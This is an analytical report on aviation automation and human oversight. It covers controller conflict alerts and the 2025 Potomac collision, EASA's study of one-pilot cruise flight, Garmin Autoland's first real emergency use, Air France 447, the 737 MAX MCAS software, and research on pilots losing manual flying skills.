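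The benefit of matching a controller's style may be small. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* reports simulations with fourteen controllers in which matching had little effect. In questionnaires, the controllers rated advice more favourably if they thought it came from a person. They also varied in how consistently they solved similar problems, so some controllers have no stable style to match.

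*A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning each controller's preferences from data and recommending solutions similar to their own. Controllers might well accept more advice as a result, but that helps only when the advice is good. A bad recommendation in a controller's own style could be harder to spot than an odd-looking one, and software that copies a controller's habits may also copy their mistakes. Unfamiliar advice can be risky too, because a controller with only seconds to decide may not be able to work out whether it is safe.

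### The alert before the 2025 collision

In the January 2025 collision near Reagan National, an automated system detected the conflict, but the aircraft still collided. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew of an Army helicopter about an airliner approaching from the south. The helicopter's instructor pilot said they had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the pilot had probably picked out the wrong aircraft from a cluster of lights.

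The tower's conflict alert went off 26 seconds before the collision, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Six seconds later, the controller asked the Army helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, and three seconds after that told them to pass behind it. One of the Army pilots happened to press the transmit switch at that moment, which blocked most of the instruction. With 15 seconds left, the instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation.

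FAA orders require a controller who recognises that two aircraft are dangerously close to issue a safety alert immediately, giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, a turn, climb or descent. The NTSB found that a standard alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. But it noted that the controller was short of both time and attention, and that asking a question takes less thought than composing an alert. Wilson's presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), adds that the controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier.

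The software flagged the danger and the controller reacted within seconds, so this was not a typical case of automation bias. If the controller relied too much on anything, it was the helicopter crew's assurance that they could see the airliner. Wilson points out that visual separation had worked many times before, which made it harder to notice when it was failing.

False alarms may have made things worse. The NTSB cites research on 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities and an estimate that 81–87% of alerts are a nuisance. Investigators found five alerts at Reagan in the 18 minutes before the accident. The system presents every alert the same way, however serious the conflict. The board worried that this desensitises controllers, although a six-second response during another conversation is not strong evidence that it did so here.

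Twenty seconds before the collision, the airliner's collision-avoidance system also warned its crew, announcing "Traffic. Traffic." without giving the other aircraft's location. The system can order a climb or descent, but it suppresses those orders below 900 feet during a descent, partly to limit nuisance alerts. In an NTSB simulation, a system using ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast, would have warned the crew 59 seconds before the collision and given the helicopter's direction.

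Software that suggested a resolution might have helped the controller by supplying the words of a safety alert. But the systems at NATS and Maastricht are designed for cruising aircraft that follow a controller's instructions. This collision happened about 300 feet above a river, and the separation between the two aircraft depended on what one pilot could see. The NTSB put much of its emphasis on more basic problems, including a helicopter route that ran too close to a runway's approach path.

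### What Congress has proposed

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect how serious the conflict is, and then train controllers to use the improved system. An FAA manager told investigators that available software could use different colours or sounds depending on which of three detection methods had triggered the alert. That would be useful, but it is not quite what the board asked for, because the detection method alone does not show how dangerous the conflict is.

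In March 2026 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7613* proposed a task force on the alerts, with members from the controllers' union and experts in alert design. The FAA would have three months to convene it. The task force would work for a year, then report within four months. The FAA would then have eight months to write a plan and up to two years to carry it out. If everyone used all the time allowed, the improvements would be finished four and a quarter years after the bill became law, or later if the FAA extended the task force.

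House and Senate negotiators agreed on a final aviation safety bill, the ROTOR Act, on 7 December 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) emphasises ADS-B In, reviews of helicopter routes and tighter limits on military flights that do not broadcast their position. Scripps News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the equipment requirement would cover military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace. The negotiators may have changed or dropped the House's task force. Warning pilots directly has an advantage over warning a controller because it removes the radio call that failed in 2025.

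### Licences and the practice that would remain

Controllers have to keep working to stay qualified. The US regulation on tower certificates requires a controller to have worked at the tower for at least three of the previous six months, or to show again that they meet the requirements. Most FAA controllers now work under the agency's own credential, which includes a skills evaluation every two years.

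Under EU Regulation 2015/340, a controller's licence carries an endorsement for a particular unit, and the endorsement lasts at most three years. Each unit has a competence scheme that sets a minimum number of working hours and limits any continuous break from the position to 90 days. Controllers must also take refresher training and pass assessments. The UK kept a version of this regulation after leaving the EU, and NATS bases its training on it.

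These rules mostly count time at work, which is a reasonable measure of practice while controllers resolve conflicts themselves but would be a poor one if software resolved most of them. If a controller resolves 30 conflicts a week and software takes over 90% of them, the controller would need ten weeks to get the practice that one week used to provide, but would still meet any requirement based on hours. The three conflicts left each week would also tend to be the hardest, so a new controller would face difficult conflicts without having solved many easy ones.

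Maastricht experienced something like this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when traffic collapsed. Hendrickx says that working a position became boring and that the centre used high-intensity training to maintain competence. He also lists extra simulator time as a benefit of ARGOS. That would make up for some of the lost practice if managers release controllers for training even when short of staff.

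Regulators could protect that time by requiring controllers to resolve a minimum number of conflicts by hand, in real traffic or a simulator. In Europe, units could write this minimum into their competence schemes, which national authorities approve. The FAA could put one in its training orders, though a regulation would be harder to reverse.

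## Europe's study of flying airliners with one pilot at the controls

European and American rules require airlines to have two pilots in the cockpit. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study, and in June 2025 the researchers reported that they could not show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

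### The two-pilot rule and the second pilot's work

EU operating rules, like the US rule, set their own minimum of two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in turboprops with more than nine passenger seats. Certification rules are less restrictive. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) point out in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* that EASA has approved some small jets, such as the HondaJet, for a single pilot if equipment such as the autopilot is working. Even for large airliners, the certification standard only requires a crew big enough to operate the aircraft safely. The operating rule is therefore the main legal barrier to one-pilot airliners. EASA can propose changing it, but the European Commission has to adopt the change.

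One pilot usually flies while the other works the radio and watches for mistakes by both the first pilot and the automation. If the pilot who is flying becomes incapacitated, the other takes over.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from the 1980s that show how much a second pilot helps in a medical emergency. Scheduled airline flights had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The true odds for lone pilots were probably somewhat better, since accident records may omit those who recovered in time.

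Complete incapacitation occurs less than once per million flight hours. Partial incapacitation seems far more common. In the study's survey of European pilots, the 4,161 who answered questions about it reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a pilot alone for two and a half hours would be impaired about one time in 200. The estimate is rough because the survey did not define the condition, and many respondents probably counted severe fatigue. It also leaves out cases that colleagues failed to notice.

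### The manufacturers' case

The study covered two ways of flying with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are on board, but one is alone at the controls for part of the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is on board.

Manufacturers argue that modern cockpits are already automated enough for one pilot to manage long stretches of cruise. They propose adding systems, procedures and training, and see extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) as a possible step towards single-pilot operations (SiPO). Roelen and van Droogenbroeck list design aims that Airbus presented in 2022, including detecting a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, simplifying the cockpit, giving more help with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break.

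A partial precedent is the "controlled rest" that European pilots may already take in their seats while their colleague flies. It lasts up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly, whereas an eMCO rest would last two to two and a half hours.

The financial case depends on long-haul flights, which often carry a third or fourth pilot so that the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone while another rested, an airline might need only two. But Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assumed that legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, and so expected little economic benefit, while airlines would still have to pay for new equipment and training.

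Raising the limits would improve the business case but make it harder to show that the flights are safe. Pilots in one of the study's experiments worried that flights would come to depend on both pilots getting their planned rest. Waking a colleague early could then leave the crew without enough legal working time to reach the destination, giving the pilot at the controls a strong reason to hesitate when something starts to go wrong.

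### Removing the second pilot from 25 situations

The Dutch and German aerospace centres did most of the technical work. They started from a description of how two pilots handle 25 situations, from a routine handover to an engine failure or a bomb threat. For each, they considered what would change if the second pilot were asleep and whether a machine or procedure could compensate. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, the pilot survey and two simulator experiments. They produced a structured list of hazards but did not estimate how many accidents eMCO would cause.

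Cross-checking was the most widespread problem, arising in many of the 25 situations. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could generally replace a colleague's check. A lone pilot would have to check their own decisions, and someone who has misread a weather report may well misread it again.

Another problem is noticing when the lone pilot becomes incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen treated 90 seconds as the standard to match, and concluded that no existing device detects incapacitation as reliably as a co-pilot does. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if the pilot fell ill at a random moment, they would take an average of seven and a half minutes to notice. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

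The sleeping pilot is also at risk if the cabin suddenly loses pressure. At 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

Toilet breaks are a more ordinary difficulty. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, which is less than the longest planned rest. A lone pilot who could not wait would have to hand over the controls to someone who had just woken up.

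### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested how lone pilots coped with emergencies. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit at the start, and the co-pilot flew alone until deciding to call the captain back. The captain returned within a few minutes but was not supposed to act or help make decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess.

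In one scenario, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon. The cabin crew called four times over about 25 minutes, reporting that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, then in critical condition. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon airport. Four co-pilots called the captain back after the first or second report, and five waited for the last one. The researchers had deliberately made it unclear when the co-pilots should call. Some pilots said they would have waited longer on a real flight.

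In the other scenario, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated over the North Atlantic. The second failed as the captain sat down again. The co-pilot had to work through the checklists for both failures while the captain was still meant to be recovering.

The pilots rated how mentally demanding each part of the flight had been, from 0 to 10. For the parts they flew alone or with a recovering captain, the co-pilots gave a median rating of 3.0 to the medical emergency and 7.9 to the hydraulic failures. Individual ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, and two co-pilots gave the maximum. One switched off the autopilot by accident and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Several pilots said the A350's automation had made the failures manageable and that they would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

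These ratings probably understate the workload of following the procedure exactly, because in 11 of the 18 runs the captain started helping before the 15 minutes were up. The captains had also spent their rest period awake, in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. A captain who had been asleep might be just as unwilling to sit and watch, but less fit to help.

In eight runs, the co-pilot chose where to divert without waiting for the captain to recover, and in four of those the crew later changed the choice. One co-pilot had headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and found the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. In another crew, the returning captain first chose Lisbon and missed a notice about the airport. Both errors show the value of talking a decision through, but they are weaker evidence that flying alone causes such errors, because the experiment had no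 comparison flights with both pilots present throughout.

### Five crews who started at 3 a.m.

The second experiment did involve sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, studied sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking, which earlier research suggests can last up to 35 minutes. They wanted ten crews to visit an Airbus A320 simulator twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who each came once. The pilots had slept about three and a half hours before arriving at 3 a.m.

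The captains flew while the co-pilots slept in their seats, with electrodes on their faces to record their sleep. Two crews completed the full two-and-a-half-hour segment, in which the co-pilots slept for an average of 99 minutes. For the other three crews, the researchers closed the destination airport after 67 minutes, so that the captain had to wake the co-pilot. An engine fire followed three minutes later. The two crews who completed the segment faced the same fire 40 minutes afterward.

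Fischer and colleagues measured the average time from the start of the fire to each step in dealing with it:

| Step | Rest completed (2 crews) | Rest interrupted (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pressed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

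The crews with a newly woken co-pilot were almost as fast on the urgent steps. Most of the gap on the last step, which is not urgent, came from one crew that took 11 minutes. But one of the three woken co-pilots judged himself unfit to help, so the captain had to do both jobs. The test conditions were also fairly easy, since the co-pilots with usable recordings woke from light sleep, in the morning, and had a few minutes before the fire began. The experiment also mostly measured speed, which sleep inertia tends to affect less than accuracy.

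The captains who stayed awake may be the greater concern. Four of the five reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The two who flew the full segment averaged at least 8 on a nine-point sleepiness scale from 30 to 90 minutes into it. They were also bored and had a low workload. Bainbridge warned about this situation, in which long, uneventful monitoring is followed by a sudden need to act.

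It is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone. Any crew might tire after so little sleep, and there was again no comparison flight with two pilots awake. The captains also had to do without the coffee and snacks they normally use to stay alert. Some said they had moved less and made fewer calls to avoid waking the co-pilot, a drawback of eMCO that studying the lone pilot's instruments would not reveal.

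The pilots also raised a longer-term problem. New co-pilots learn much of the job by working beside experienced captains, and they would have less chance to do so if one pilot were often asleep. This deskilling would add to the loss of manual flying skill that more automation might bring.

### What the conclusion means

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that eMCO is unsafe. EASA requires the same level of safety as today's two-pilot flights, so those who want the change must show that eMCO meets it. One-pilot cruise could be very safe by everyday standards and still fall short. For example, if it raised the rate of fatal accidents from one in ten million flights to two in ten million, few passengers would notice, but the level of safety would not be equivalent.

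The experiments were too small to show whether one pilot at the controls is as safe as two. The A350 runs ended once the crew had chosen an airport, so nobody had to land. Even if all 18 runs had ended in a safe landing, there would be about a one in twenty chance of that result if the failure rate in such emergencies were 15%. The pilots' mistakes do not prove that one pilot is less safe, since two-pilot crews also make mistakes.

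Zon and Roelen also note several times that they could not judge the planned systems because the manufacturers had given no details. A regulator cannot give credit for a safeguard it has not seen, although a manufacturer could fairly object that the experiments used today's cockpits, which nobody proposes to fly with one pilot at the controls. More data alone would not solve the problems of cross-checking and detecting incapacitation, because somebody would first have to build a working substitute for the second pilot in those tasks.

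### Unions, manufacturers and regulators

*Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the groups the project consulted, including the pilots' federations IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association, the airline association IATA, the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer, and the FAA. Pilots' unions have jobs to protect, but their members would also be the ones flying alone. Manufacturers could sell aircraft that cost less to crew, and airlines could save on wages. EASA has to consider the industry's proposals, but it would also have to answer for an accident.

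Unions opposed single-pilot operations before the study began. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a 2019 paper on their dangers by ALPA, the largest US pilots' union. Ferraiuolo describes growing criticism of the concept and increasing attention from unions and professional associations. Because the topic was sensitive, EASA asked the project to stop updating its own website and kept the project out of public conferences. Fischer and colleagues suspect that the politics, the early start and the lack of pay made it harder to recruit pilots.

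EASA accepted the findings and said that cockpit technology would have to develop before the agency further explored flights with one pilot at the controls. It redirected its rulemaking towards using advanced technology on flights with two pilots. In the longer term, it envisages a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the pilots' alertness and guard against security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove the benefits of these functions in normal two-pilot flying.

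It makes sense to test a monitor with two pilots on board first, because an airline could compare its alarms with what the other pilot noticed, and a missed case would be much less dangerous. Such tests would not show how pilots behave when they are alone for hours. A monitor that uses cameras to recognise drowsiness would probably rely on machine learning, which is harder to certify than conventional software.

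Observers disagreed about how much EASA's position had changed. Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, called the report a "change of heart". Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, found it unsurprising because EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would need to change. The two-pilot rules in Europe and the United States remain in place. Airbus flew a camera-guided automatic take-off in 2020, but Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe such functions as still under research in two-pilot cockpits.

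### One pilot for the whole flight

The same problems are harder to solve in SiPO because there is no second pilot to wake. During take-off and landing, a system would have to detect incapacitation almost instantly and then fly the aircraft itself. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that a single-pilot airliner would in practice need to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened.

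Some proposals put the second pilot on the ground. The airline would save little or nothing if each flight had its own ground pilot throughout. It could save money if one ground pilot watched several flights and stepped in when needed, but that pilot would face long periods of boredom and sudden emergencies. The radio link would have to be reliable and secure against attack. Another option is to train a flight attendant as a back-up pilot, who would need regular practice to stay competent.

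### Automation for when nobody can fly

Garmin's emergency Autoland has the narrower purpose of landing a small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically. It then picks an airport, announces the emergency by radio, flies there and lands.

Such a system can be worth having even if it is much less reliable than a pilot. If it landed safely 95 times in 100, it would give passengers whose only pilot had collapsed a very good chance of surviving an otherwise almost certain disaster. It would still be far too dangerous as a replacement for a healthy second pilot.

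Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, six years after Garmin introduced it. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop built in 1984, was flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two pilots when it lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had fitted the aircraft with Autoland that February. The system engaged by itself, according to FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The pilots put on oxygen masks and left the system on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. The aircraft landed at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan, and nobody was hurt.

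An automated voice announced on the tower frequency that a pilot was incapacitated, according to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*. Early news reports repeated this, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then said that both pilots had been fit to fly. FlightGlobal quotes its statement that they "consciously elected" to let the system continue because of the difficult flying conditions. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the operator considered this a conservative judgment. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, adds that the aircraft flew to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough for pilots to manage without a pressurised cabin.

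The pilots watched Autoland and could have taken over, so they kept their oversight of it. Their reliance on it here was not automation bias, since nothing suggested that it was flying badly. The flight is encouraging evidence that Autoland can land a real aircraft safely, but one landing is little evidence of how often it would fail.

It is less encouraging about detecting incapacitation, one of the main obstacles in the European study. The system engaged and reported an incapacitated pilot when both pilots were conscious. The false alarm did little harm on a short flight already heading for that airport. On an airliner over the Atlantic, it could needlessly wake a sleeping pilot or start a diversion.

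## Pilots' manual flying skills and their response when automation fails

Autoland takes over when a pilot can no longer fly, but on airliners it is usually the pilots who take over, when the automation switches off. Most of this automation is conventional software without machine learning, but airlines have used it for decades, so it provides unusually good evidence of how people supervise machines and how well they take over from them.

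### Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Search teams recovered the flight recorders two years later, and French investigators used them to reconstruct the flight's last minutes.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were cruising at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer matched, so the autopilot and automatic thrust control switched off. The flight controls also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

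| Time after the autopilot switched off | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot at the controls takes over and soon raises the nose |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

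The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automatic guidance and set a suitable pitch and thrust. Neither co-pilot called for it. The one at the controls climbed steeply, and the aircraft lost speed. His colleague told him several times to descend, but he only reduced the climb. When the stall warning sounded, he applied full thrust and kept raising the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. By the time the captain came back, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

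The instruments made the problem harder to understand. The crew saw messages about the systems that had switched off, but none indicated that the speed readings differed. The flight director, whose guidance bars pilots follow, disappeared and came back several times and may have encouraged the climb. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it was silent for much of the stall and started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose.

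If the co-pilot was following the guidance bars, he was arguably showing automation bias. His response to the stall warning was closer to the opposite error, because the warning was correct and neither co-pilot ever mentioned it. Crews in earlier incidents had tended to treat such warnings as false, and the investigators thought other crews might well do the same.

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. But the co-pilots knew what was coming in the exercise, and they had not practised it at high altitude, where an aircraft cruises much closer to a stall. They also got no practice at work, because the autopilot flies the cruise. The accident is therefore better evidence that the co-pilots had failed to acquire a skill, which the definition of deskilling includes, than that they had lost one.

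In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found no certain causal link between their errors and the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The appeals court fined each company the maximum €225,000, and both said they would appeal.

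Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) contrasts the verdict with the investigators' report, which it describes as focused mainly on the pilots. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because the investigators also listed the training gap, the unclear displays and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. If the verdict stands, a company that relies on people to take over from its machines may be criminally liable for failing to prepare them to do so.

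### The 737 MAX and the pilot's expected response

The automation stopped working on Air France 447, but on two Boeing 737 MAX flights it kept working with false data. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots could stop MCAS with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle.

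The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes two crashes in which the sensor was wrong. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these movements, and 189 people died. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft still tended strongly to dive and they had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then lowered the nose once more, and 157 people died.

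A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. They switched off the motor and landed safely, so the fault was survivable. But even they switched it off only after MCAS had activated several times.

When Boeing assessed the safety of MCAS, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted activation, correct it at once without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure if it continued. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are, so Boeing was in effect treating the pilots as a safeguard.

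Boeing's simulator tests were easier than the real failure because they moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Those crews had to work out which of several symptoms mattered, instead of dealing with one clear symptom as the test pilots did.

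Even in a simulator, one Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and described the condition as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee (2020) contrasted this with federal guidelines that assume pilots respond within four seconds. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, published by AirlineRatings, gives the limit as three seconds. CBS News reports that the test result dated from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but that Boeing never told the FAA. The first activation on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, so a pilot who took as long as Boeing's would have responded only after it ended.

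Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect", the German broadcaster DW reported. Other manufacturers following the same guidelines could therefore make the same mistake. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA and called for better ways to check such assumptions, including when several alerts go off at once.

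These accidents are weak evidence that pilots have lost skill. The House committee found that pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, so even excellent ones would have struggled to diagnose the problem. They were responsible for overseeing the system, but not knowing about it left them without much of the practical ability to do so.

### What pilots can still do without automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) used a simulator to test 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. The researchers switched off parts of the automation and counted significant errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

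The 16 pilots had retained their hand-flying skills fairly well. During the arrival, they missed 8% of their speed targets with the autopilot on, 23% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 15% by hand without it. With so few pilots, those differences could be due to chance. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The 16 pilots did much worse at the thinking that manual flying requires. The flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and changes course at each point on the route. Without it, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the minimum altitude. None of them practised this kind of navigation at work.

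The researchers also made all the airspeed indicators give false readings, much as happened on Air France 447, and disabled the system that would normally announce such a fault. All 16 pilots noticed something was odd, but 15 let the aircraft slow until the stick shaker went off, and half set it off at least four times. This suggests the Air France crew's confusion was not unusual, although 14 of the 16 responded to the first shake by lowering the nose, which the Air France co-pilot did not do.

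About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off the stick shaker more often. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the skill to do it themselves. That is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if some pilots were just distracted that day.

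Other researchers have found a greater decline in hand-flying skills. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots followed the path to the runway less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 57 Airbus pilots with different levels of practice and training on a 45-minute approach and landing.

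The two sets of findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Casner's team counted large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within the limits. The lost precision may not matter on a calm day, but it leaves less room for error in a crosswind with an engine out.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested the manual flying skills of 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fares airline. Each flew a simulator approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind, and no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust, then had to abandon the landing. An examiner judged that a significant proportion flew poorly, even though all of them had just passed their annual licence check. Pilots who had recently done more hand-flying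 performed better, especially at controlling airspeed, while long-term experience of manual flying mattered less. Ebbatson and three colleagues published the experiment as a journal article in 2010.

### Whether automation caused the loss

These studies all compared pilots or conditions at one point in time rather than following the same pilots as they came to rely more on automation, so the results could have other explanations.

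| Study | Pilots | Main comparison | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 | The same pilots with more and less automation | Some may never have had the missing skills |
| Ebbatson | 66 | More and less recent hand-flying | Better pilots may choose to hand-fly more |
| *Flying the Needles* | 126 | Short-haul and long-haul, captains and first officers | Long-haul pilots make fewer flights and may differ in other ways |

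Age and rank are unlikely to explain the long-haul result. Haslbeck and Hoermann grouped pilots by both rank and fleet, and fleet was the strongest predictor, while rank and age had only minor effects. But the long-haul pilots made two or three landings a month, compared with 16 or 17 for the short-haul pilots, and they would land less often even without autopilots. The result is therefore good evidence that lack of practice erodes skill, but weaker evidence that automation is the cause.

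Ebbatson avoided the fleet problem by testing pilots at one airline on one family of aircraft. Testing them straight after a licence check probably also narrowed the differences between them. The remaining difficulty is that the pilots largely chose how often to hand-fly, and less confident ones may have avoided it.

The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. The modern results show a similar pattern, which makes it more likely that disuse is the cause. But airline pilots still supervise the automation every working day, which may preserve some of what the 1971 pilots forgot.

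A better test would randomly assign airline pilots to hand-fly more or fewer approaches for six months and examine them before and after. The simulator experiments published in 2025 for Europe's study of flying airliners with one pilot at the controls tested how crews handled emergencies, but did not compare pilots who had practised hand-flying with pilots who had not.

### What regulators require and advise

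Airline pilots must return to a simulator regularly for training and checks. Passing a check shows only that a pilot meets a minimum standard on mostly familiar exercises. Ebbatson found that pilots who had passed a check that same day could still fly poorly on a harder task. The Air France investigators similarly criticised simulator training because pilots who know roughly which failure is coming don't experience the surprise that can disrupt a real crew.

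US and European rules also require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, some or all of which can be in a simulator. If a pilot hand-flies for five minutes around each landing, three landings provide 15 minutes of practice in three months. One of the Air France co-pilots had flown 99 hours in the three months before the accident but made only six landings. He had been at the controls on the way to Rio to keep his qualification current. Landings also don't maintain the skills his crew needed at 35,000 feet.

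Upset training teaches pilots to prevent and recover from stalls and other dangerous attitudes. In 2013 the FAA adopted a rule requiring airline pilots to practise recovering from a full stall and flying by hand with unreliable airspeed. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. Europe has introduced its own requirements. This training addresses what went wrong on Air France 447 much more directly than counting landings. Its effect on accidents is hard to measure, because airliners stall so rarely that several years without such an accident would prove little.

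In Casner's experiment, the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the nine who did not. The groups were tiny, and the researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. If so, the remedy is to make the exercises more varied and less predictable, which costs little if the simulator session is already booked.

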